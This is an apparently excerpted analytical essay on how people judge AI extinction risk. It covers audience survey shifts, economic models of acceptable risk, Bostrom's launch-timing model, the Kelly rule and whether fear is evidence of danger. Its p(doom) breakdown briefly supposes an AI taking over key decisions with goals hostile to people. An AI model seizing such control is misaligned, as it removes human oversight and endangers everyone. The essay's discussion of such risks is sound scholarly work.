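If attitudes to AI came mainly from a stable level of risk tolerance, new arguments wouldn't change them much. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that advanced AI would cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments, and both he and the audience asked Soares questions. The event took about an hour.

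Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report results for the 89 audience members who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. They estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

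The median makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the middle person moved up one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The change depended on what people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

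The audience was self-selected. People who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are probably more worried than most, so their starting estimate of 50% is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him. Still, the pattern fits a change in beliefs better than a change in temperament, since newcomers had the most to learn.

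### Do specialists differ in tolerance or in belief?

Specialists have already heard most of the arguments, and they still disagree. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the average was 16.2%.

Those two figures imply a wide range of beliefs. Half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so for the average to reach 16.2%, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. They may also differ in risk tolerance, but beliefs this far apart are enough to explain the disagreement.

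This counts against the idea that the two sides agree on the odds and differ only in how much risk they will accept. An anxious temperament could still raise the estimates themselves. Career choice could also produce a similar pattern. Kestin and Soares point out that people who choose to work in AI may be inclined to think it less dangerous, and someone who thought it likely to kill everyone might well have chosen another job.

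To test whether risk tolerance shapes attitudes to AI, a researcher could ask specialists how willing they generally are to take risks, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and what chance of one they would accept for a stated benefit. If bold specialists gave lower estimates than cautious ones with similar expertise, temperament would be a plausible cause. If boldness predicted the chance they would accept but not their estimates, temperament would affect only whether they consider the risk worth taking.

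### Worry, priorities and slowing down

Opinion polls on AI don't usually measure risk tolerance. A common question is whether respondents agree with a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, according to Kestin and Soares. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, as did 93% of the audience at Soares's talk before it began.

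The voters who agreed need not think extinction is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably call it a priority, because even that chance of losing everyone is worth a great deal of effort to prevent. She could be very willing to take risks in general and still want governments to reduce this one, if doing so requires little sacrifice.

Support for slowing AI down is also a separate attitude, because it depends on what a person thinks a slowdown would achieve. People who are terrified of AI might oppose a slowdown because they expect another country to carry on regardless, and others might support one to give workers time to retrain, even if they aren't worried about extinction.

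In the example at the start, Ben, Carla and Dan all wanted to stop. A poll about worry would count only Ben and Carla as worried, because Dan is calm. A poll about the likelihood of catastrophe would separate Ben, who thinks it improbable, from the other two. Neither poll would show that Ben and Dan would accept only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, while Carla would accept 5%. To learn that, the pollster would have to describe a benefit and ask each of them for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept in return.

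## How much risk of catastrophe a given risk tolerance would accept

Few people have considered what chance of catastrophe they would accept, so many would be guessing if a pollster asked. Some economists and philosophers have tried to calculate an answer, using evidence about how people value money and their own lives. Their results range from zero to 97%, mainly because they make different assumptions about what benefits AI would bring and how much those are worth.

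### When to switch the machine off

Jones imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. A planner who cares about all people equally decides how many years, T, to run it. Every year, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a chance δ (delta) that humanity ends. Starting from a consumption of c₀ per person, the results after T years are:

Consumption per person: c = c₀ × e^(gT)

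Probability of survival: e^(−δT)

For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, that survivors then consume the same amount forever, and that death has a utility of zero. The planner therefore chooses T to maximize e^(−δT) × u(c). The size of the population and the weight on future years don't affect the choice, because they scale the gains and losses equally.

Running the AI for slightly longer costs δ × u(c) per year, the chance of losing everything times what there is to lose. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should keep going while the gain is larger than the cost, which is the same as saying:

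v(c) < g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American. A 40-year-old's life is worth roughly $10 million by the usual American estimates, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times the $40,000 or so that the average American consumes in a year.

Suppose that g is 10%, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and that δ is 1%. Then g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today.

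How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With γ = 1 and present consumption set to 1, Jones's formula gives v(c) = 6 + ln(c). This reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, which means consumption has grown about 55-fold. That growth takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. With γ = 2, the formula is v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%.

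| γ | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever γ is. Jones made up both values of δ, but he says they surely fall within our uncertainty about the real danger. With γ = 1, raising δ from 1% to 2% reduces the total risk the planner accepts from a third to zero.

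When γ = 1, a safer AI can also lead the planner to accept a large total risk. If the yearly danger is only 0.1%, the planner would run the AI for 940 years and accept a 61% total chance of extinction. By the same formulas, the total never exceeds about 5.4% when γ is 2, or about 3% when γ is 3, however safe each year is, because extra consumption soon adds too little to well-being to justify more risk.

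### Richer people and longer lives

People with the same γ can still accept different amounts of risk, because a year of life is worth more to someone who consumes more. With γ = 2, v(c) is 6 for the average American, 13 for someone who consumes twice as much and 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much. If δ is 2%, the average American would refuse to switch the AI on. The poorer person would run it for more than five years and accept a total risk of about 10%, because she has more to gain from growth.

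In the seven-country survey of attitudes to AI policy, by contrast, people with high incomes had a weaker preference for safety over innovation. This suggests that Jones's model is a poor guide to what rich and poor people will say in a poll. It doesn't refute the model, because the survey asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, where the rich may expect to gain more or lose less.

In a second model, Jones makes extinction a one-off risk at the moment people adopt the AI, and asks how large it can be before they should refuse. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest acceptable risk for three possible benefits:

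| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, infinite wealth is hardly worth more than fast growth. Life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption can raise utility by only a sixth. If the alternative were no growth at all, that gain would justify a risk of 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people most of the way to the ceiling anyway, so the justified risk is half that.

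Longer lives matter much more than extra money, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units". In the simplest case, where nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the value at stake, so it could justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

Caring more about the future can make the planner either more cautious or bolder. When Jones lowers the discount rate and γ is 2, the extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite wealth falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys more value. If the AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. The result depends so heavily on a guess about medicine that it is not much use to a decision-maker.

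### What γ leaves out

A planner with γ = 1 needn't be brave to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because γ concerns only consumption. Attitudes to death enter Jones's model separately, through the value of a year of life. If γ is 2 and δ is 2%, a planner who values a year of life at six years of consumption never switches the AI on, while one who values it at three years of consumption runs the AI for four years and accepts a total risk of about 8%.

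Even the value of a year of life may be the wrong measure, because it comes from how people value their own survival. Jones acknowledges that in his model, a 10% chance of extinction is just as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks should be lower.

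In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise a related problem with their own model, which uses the same family of utility functions. They point out that a person may accept a risk of her own death more readily than a risk of extinction, because her children can outlive her. The model also uses one number for both people's willingness to let consumption vary over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, but they doubt that we can infer anything about the second from the first. They advise treating their results with caution.

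### The same p(doom), a different gamble

People often summarise their view of AI with one number, p(doom), their probability that it will cause extinction or something as bad. Growiec and Prettner break it into four parts:

- p₁ is the chance that AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that such an AI then takes over the most important decisions.
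- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, they go wrong later and it can't correct them.

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. If p₁ is 100%, p₂ is 80%, and p₃ and p₄ are both 10%, it is about 15%. In this model, explosive growth benefits people only if an AI takes over and keeps acting in their interest. The chance of that is about 6% in the first case and 65% in the second, so two people with the same risk tolerance and a similar p(doom) could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead.

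Growiec and Prettner conclude that when γ is above 1, which they consider realistic, a planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction and might give up the technology if she couldn't eliminate that risk. If utility has no upper limit, the possible gains could outweigh the danger, but she would still pay a lot for safety.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual American output per person. A planner can therefore spend money to reduce the risk instead of simply accepting or refusing it.

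All of this assumes that refusing is safe, apart from ordinary mortality. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute this in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). If people already have dangerous technologies, they argue, further development can reduce the total risk by producing better safeguards sooner and by making people rich enough to want to pay for them. Growth and survival would then not conflict, up to some rate of development. But if AI itself is the main danger, this argument for faster growth in general only weakly supports faster AI.

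### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also denies that refusing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is safe, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation she has only months to live, and if it succeeds she gains many healthy years.

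Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine might keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if:

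(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Jones found a similar limit for longer lives when γ was 2 or 3, because his result also depends mainly on years of life.

The patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, so Bostrom next lets the risk fall over time as safety research advances. Waiting has a cost, because people have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would cost as many expected years of life as it saved. In his model, that happens when the risk has fallen to:

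(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk is already lower than this, people should launch immediately. If it starts at 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
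| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense only when safety improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very quickly, people don't need to wait long.

### Impatience and the thousandth year

So far, the thousandth year of a person's life has counted as much as the next one. Bostrom relaxes this in two ways.

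The first is to discount future years, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, the largest acceptable risk therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. In the timing model, a planner facing a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year would wait 11.3 years instead of 9.4. However, if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

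The second is to let extra years lose value as a life gets longer, using the same kind of formula that economists use for consumption. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He sets γ for years of life at 0.26, a typical figure from health economics, and finds that this makes the best launch times somewhat later but doesn't change the overall pattern.

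But a γ of 0.26 implies very little caution. If the value of a life of L years is proportional to L^(1 − 0.26), a person should accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining lifespan, and up to 93% for 1,400 years. If she would accept only 10% to double it, her γ would have to be about 0.85, and her limit for 1,400 years would be about 42%, even without discounting. So a fairly ordinary reluctance to gamble with one's life is enough to cut the 97% by more than half.

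Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build the system and a pause between building and releasing it. He expects researchers to learn the most about safety just after the system exists, when they can test it directly. He therefore often favours building it quickly and then pausing for a few months or years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would be longer if safety tests kept failing.

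The best time to launch also depends on who is choosing. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an earlier launch is generally in their interest. With a 3% discount rate and no change in the quality of life, someone with five years left to live should accept a risk of up to 87% to gain a life expectancy of 1,400 years, while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 34%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people would usually favour an earlier launch.

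### What the critics say

The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees with Bostrom that superintelligence might bring radical life extension, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects above all to counting only people who exist now. Bostrom says he is leaving future generations for later work, but Häggström points out that many living people care about those generations, so even an analysis of existing people's interests should include them.

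A little concern for future people can greatly reduce the risk that people alive today would accept. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. In Bostrom's model, the best launch date for people alive today is in about nine years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of future people, they could wait about 22 years. The risk would then be about 16%, half as high, and they would still have a life expectancy of almost 700 years.

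Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that superintelligence kills. His first calculation therefore gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for each survivor. One reader objected that almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, although the first is arguably worse because it would probably leave no one to carry on.

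Bostrom replied that the first model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added the later models because the first leaves out so much. He also said there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technological progress to continue. His reply is a fair defence of the 97% figure, and he states in the paper that his models don't support any particular policy. Still, launching can be optimal in the timing model at a risk of 32%, so the objection applies to that model too.

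Critics have also questioned whether people would get the benefits. If a successful launch had only a 10% chance of extending lives to 1,400 years, and people would otherwise live for 40 more years, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would fall from 97% to 77%. Ordinary medical research might also find ways to slow ageing without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer delay. And if survivors might live in conditions worse than death, life expectancy is the wrong thing to maximise.

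Häggström doubts that most people want this bargain. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He offers no survey to support this. He also thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

### Taking a small risk many times

Most of these calculations concern a single decision, but people may have to make similar decisions repeatedly. Suppose a society will accept any new technology that carries no more than a 2% risk of extinction, the limit Aaronson suggested for himself. If it accepts 35 technologies, each with a 2% risk, and the risks are independent, its chance of surviving them all is 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, it would have to limit the risk from each technology to about 0.06%.

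That doesn't by itself make the repeated gamble irrational. As with Aaronson's Faust parameter, a limit of 2% implies a benefit that makes life about 2% more valuable. Thirty-five such benefits, compounded, would roughly double the value of life, which offsets halving the chance of survival.

But these benefits may not continue. If they consist of greater wealth and γ is 2, the value of life can never rise by more than a sixth from its current level, so the society could justify at most seven of these gambles. A society that set its limit based on the first technology and never reconsidered would keep taking risks for almost no benefit.

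The risks may not be independent either. If the only danger is a 2% chance that every system of a certain kind is lethal, the first launch will show whether they are, and the other 34 add nothing to the risk. But if each new system is more powerful than the last, surviving the earlier launches is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

### The Kelly rule

The Kelly criterion is a gambler's rule for how much to stake on repeated bets. Suppose a woman starts with $1,000 and each day can bet any part of her money on a coin toss that doubles her stake or loses it. She guesses correctly 75% of the time, so every dollar she bets returns $1.50 on average.

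If she bets everything each day, she will have about $7,600 on average after five days, but there is a 76% chance that she will have lost everything. After 50 days, the chance that she still has any money is less than one in a million.

Suppose instead that she bets a fraction f of her money each time. A win multiplies her money by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Her long-run growth rate is then:

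0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.5, so she should bet half her money each day. For an even-money bet like this one, the Kelly fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Over many days, her money will grow by about 14% a day, and she will almost certainly end up richer than someone who bets any other fixed fraction.

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses this rule to answer Aaronson's argument that opponents of nuclear power did great harm by blocking a useful technology. Alexander agrees about nuclear power. He thinks technology is a very good bet that society should usually take, because society can recover from its losses, as it did from leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he compares developing a technology that could destroy the world to betting everything. If people try ten things like nuclear power, each with an even chance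 of going badly, a few people may die in accidents while everyone else lives in abundance, but with ten things like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is one in 1,024.

The difference between recoverable and unrecoverable losses is real, but the Kelly rule doesn't establish how much risk of an unrecoverable loss to accept. Several commenters on Alexander's Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the rule maximises expected utility only if utility is logarithmic. A person with linear utility should bet everything every time, while a person with logarithmic utility should never accept any chance of losing all her money, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

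Jones's planner with γ = 1 also has logarithmic utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. The two results differ because Jones gives death a utility of zero, while the Kelly rule treats ruin as infinitely bad. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how bad extinction is compared with the benefits, which the Kelly rule can't determine. If extinction were infinitely bad, nobody could have justified the first vaccination, which must have carried some tiny chance of creating a lethal germ. Alexander uses this example too, and he doesn't claim that society should never take such a risk.

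One reader replied that refusing to develop AI is the real all-or-nothing bet, since it gives up every possible benefit. That would be true of a permanent ban, but not of a delay, which people can end later. However, as Bostrom emphasises, those who die during a delay lose their chance at a longer life.

Another reader thought the Kelly rule supports AI research, because researchers can divide it into many small bets and raise the stakes only while things go well. This is good advice when people would survive a failure and learn from it. It doesn't help with a system that could kill everyone the first time it fails, because that risk can't be divided into smaller bets.

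## Whether fear is evidence of danger

To compare the danger of AI with the danger they would accept, people need an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody has a reliable one. Many people do have a feeling about it, though. A woman who feels afraid whenever she reads about AI might ask whether her fear is evidence about AI or only about herself.

### When fear fits

Philosophers call an emotion *fitting* when its object has the feature the emotion concerns. Fear concerns danger, so it is fitting when its object is dangerous. Magalotti and Kriegel, in *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, call danger the "formal object" of fear, much as truth is the formal object of belief. They also hold that people can be justified or unjustified in feeling afraid. Fear of an onrushing truck is justified, for example, but fear of a peanut rolling across the floor isn't.

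Fear can be justified even when it isn't fitting, that is, when the feared object isn't dangerous. A robbery victim has every reason to fear a realistic toy gun, although it can't shoot her. Fear would be fitting for a child who mistakes a loaded pistol for a toy, because the pistol is dangerous, even though the child has no reason to be afraid.

A thing can be dangerous without ever doing harm. A revolver with one bullet in its six chambers is dangerous even if the person who pulls the trigger hears only a click. People who feared a technology that never hurt anyone may have been right to fear it, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether their fear was justified.

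### Seeing danger or wondering about it

The philosopher Christine Tappolet argues in *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions* that emotions are perceptions. On this view, a frightened person is aware of danger somewhat as a person looking at a tomato is aware of its colour.

People can stay afraid of a spider they know is harmless. If fear were simply a judgement that the spider is dangerous, they would be contradicting themselves. Tappolet instead treats such fear as a kind of perceptual illusion, like a stick that looks bent in water even to someone who knows it's straight. Such illusions don't make eyesight useless, and by the same reasoning a few unfounded fears don't make fear useless.

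Sabine Roeser, a philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, defends a related view of technological risk. She argues that emotions such as sympathy and indignation can alert people to moral problems that a count of expected deaths leaves out. For example, a dam might supply a city with power while endangering a village that never agreed to it. A villager's indignation may be a response to real unfairness, but he could be right about the unfairness while knowing nothing about whether the dam will break.

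The philosopher Michael Brady doubts that fear can justify a belief in danger the way sight can justify a belief about colour. *Emotional Insight* (2016), which summarises the argument of his book of the same name, starts with how emotions affect attention. A walker who is afraid of a bull can't easily stop attending to it and feels a need to find out whether it really is dangerous, so she looks at the horns, the fence and the distance to the gate. Someone who sees a red tomato feels no need to look for reasons to think it's red. According to a review of *Emotional Insight*, Brady holds that people don't normally conclude that they are in danger just because they feel afraid. They look for facts that bear on whether the fear is correct, and if the walker finds that the fence is broken, the broken fence, not her fear, justifies her belief that she is in danger.

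In *Emotions are dangerous, they can't be proven wrong*, Brady recommends that people treat an emotion as a question to investigate. The advice is sensible but hard to follow because, as he also thinks, the need to find reasons often biases people's thinking. A man frightened by a headline about AI may read ten articles about AI disasters and nothing by anyone who disagrees. He would find many reasons for his fear this way even if the headline were wrong.

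*The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* answers arguments like Brady's by extending the comparison with perception. People do sometimes check what they see. A woman who glimpses a figure in her garden at night will look again, but the first glimpse already gave her some reason to think somebody was there.

Fear may also contain information that a person can't put into words. *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* points out that fear may respond to subtle signs of a threat. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say what is wrong. If her unease is usually right, her colleagues would be foolish to ignore it until she finds the reason.

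*Affective justification* (Harrison, 2021) argues that reliability isn't enough to justify belief. Philosophers often make this point with an imaginary clairvoyant whose hunches are always right but who has no reason to trust them. Harrison thinks that emotions can justify beliefs when they come from a learned competence. The nurse learned hers from hundreds of patients, whose later health showed whether she had been right to worry. An AI engineer could develop a similar sense for when a system is about to fail, but nobody has had practice predicting human extinction.

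### A test for fear

A person's fear is evidence of danger only if the person is more likely to feel it when the danger is real than when it isn't.

Suppose that 100 out of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous, and that a woman is afraid of 90% of the dangerous ones and 60% of the safe ones. She will fear 90 dangerous technologies and 540 safe ones. If all she knows about a new technology is that it frightens her, the chance that it's dangerous is 90 out of 630, or about 14%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

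P(dangerous, given fear) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

She misses few dangerous technologies, but she also fears many safe ones, so her fear only raises the probability that a technology is dangerous from 10% to 14%. Her calm is much better evidence. Only ten of the 370 technologies she is calm about are dangerous, so her calm lowers the probability to 2.7%.

The table shows how the result changes for people with different habits of fear, if 10% of technologies are dangerous:

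| Dangerous technologies feared | Safe technologies feared | Chance of danger when afraid | Chance of danger when calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |

The person in the last row overlooks four out of five dangerous technologies, but anyone who knows him has good reason to take his fear seriously. The person in the first row is afraid of nearly everything, so her fear is not evidence of danger. Neither is fear left over from a horror film, because the film would have caused it whether or not the technology was dangerous.

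If ten people like the woman in the example are all afraid of the same technology, and their fears are independent, the chance that it's dangerous rises to about 86%. If they are all afraid because they saw the same misleading documentary, they provide no more evidence than one of them would. The fear of a million people may therefore be very strong evidence or almost none, depending on what caused it. People can also count the same evidence twice. If a woman is afraid only because of a safety report that she has already used to raise her estimate of the danger, she shouldn't raise it again because she is afraid.

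Fear may also be better evidence of how bad an accident would be than of how likely it is. People tend to dread hazards they think are catastrophic and uncontrollable, so a dreaded technology may well be one whose accidents would be terrible.

### How often past alarms were right

A researcher filling in the table for real people would need to list technologies without regard to whether anyone had feared them, then find out which were feared and which were dangerous. Historians of health scares usually start with the scares, so they leave out the technologies that nobody worried about. They can estimate how often alarms were right, but not how much more likely an alarm was when the danger was real than when it was not.

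The sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. He chose old cases because scientists had since had time to learn more about them. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources* of his book of the same name, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings hyped by sources or journalists were as likely to be valid as those that got routine coverage. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were valid more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also valid more often than those that appeared amid other health scares.

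On this evidence, the source of a warning is a better guide to whether the danger is real than how much alarm the warning causes. But Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT met neither of Mazur's conditions. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered other recent scares, including a false one about cranberries.

The European Environment Agency, an EU body, published a larger review on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious possible harm before they have proof. Critics say this leads to needless regulation of imaginary dangers. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched for examples using terms like "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm,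 most of them from a few books, including Mazur's.

Only four cases met the definition of a regulatory false positive, which required that a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity didn't pose that risk.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
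| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner count four false positives and conclude that they are rare and that worry about them is misplaced. But the count is a misleading guide to whether fear is evidence of danger, because it leaves out mistaken fears that didn't lead to government restrictions. For example, some parents feared that the MMR vaccine caused autism. Large studies found no link, but the case isn't among the four because governments never restricted the vaccine.

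The share of alarms that were right depends on how the doubtful cases are counted. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either a real risk or a false positive, 28 (88%) were real. The share falls to 65% if the 11 unregulated alarms were also false, and to 37% if the 32 undecided ones were too.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem than the categories. The list includes only cases that someone had called a false alarm, so the review tests how often those critics were right. It found that they were often wrong, for example about acid rain and second-hand smoke. It can't establish how often alarms in general are false, because nobody compiled a list of all alarms.

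The verdicts are also open to dispute. The analysis first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that its criteria could label even nonexistent risks "real", for instance by treating an ambiguous statistical association as a known cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They list the cranberry scare as undecided, while the review of Mazur's book calls it false. The agency isn't neutral, as its volume also includes *More or less precaution?*, a chapter defending precaution against its opponents.

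### Why a useful alarm is usually false

An alarm doesn't have to be right very often to be worth having. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why people and other animals have so many needless fears. Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories, and a lion attack would cost 10,000. If running gives complete protection, it pays whenever:

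chance of a lion > cost of running / cost of an attack = 100 / 10,000 = 1%

An animal that runs from noises with a 2% chance of being a lion will run for nothing 98 times out of 100, but it will still be better off on average than one that stays put. (Nesse writes that 99% of its responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the 1% threshold, where running and staying put cost the same on average. The animal will also run from louder noises that are more likely to be a lion.)

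The same calculation applies to any precaution. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $1,000 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%, so the alarm that prompts it can be false almost 999 times out of 1,000. If the precaution would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.2%.

Fear can be worth acting on without being good evidence of danger. An alarmed animal does well to run, even though it would be wrong to believe that there is probably a lion. In the same way, a person can take a sensible precaution against a technology while thinking it's probably safe.

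Her fear might not affect what she should do. If it raises her estimate of the danger from 10% to 14%, a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1% was already worth taking when she was calm. Her fear changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 10% and 14%. For example, a precaution that costs 120 and averts a loss of 1,000 has a threshold of 12%.

One of the four false positives in the European review began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came.

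Hansen and Tickner report that the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine had given complete protection and done no harm, spending $135 million on it would have been worthwhile if the chance of another such pandemic was above about 2 to 3.5%. The real threshold was higher because the vaccine was neither completely protective nor harmless. Even so, Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious in hindsight that the decision to spend the money was wrong.

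Nesse points out that more information can reduce false alarms without making anyone less safe. In 1976, British researchers injected six volunteers with the swine flu virus, and only four fell ill, all with minor symptoms. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. That would have cost less than vaccinating everyone immediately, but other officials feared that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people began to fall ill.

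### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The German philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument for leaning towards fear. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that when a technology might do enormous harm, people should give more weight to bad prophecies about it than to good ones.

Jonas gave several reasons. Modern technology takes such large steps that a single mistake may be disastrous, whereas evolution proceeds by small steps and can withstand many mistakes. A technology also becomes harder to change once people rely on it, so they need to be most careful at the start. And although a person may gamble with what is hers, no generation has the right to gamble with humanity's existence.

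He also thought that people often discover what they value only when they imagine losing it, an idea he called the heuristics of fear. Since nobody is naturally afraid on behalf of people who will live centuries from now, he wanted his readers to cultivate that fear deliberately. Imagining the worst may teach them how much there is to lose, but the fear it produces is not evidence that the loss is likely, because they would feel it whether or not the danger was real.

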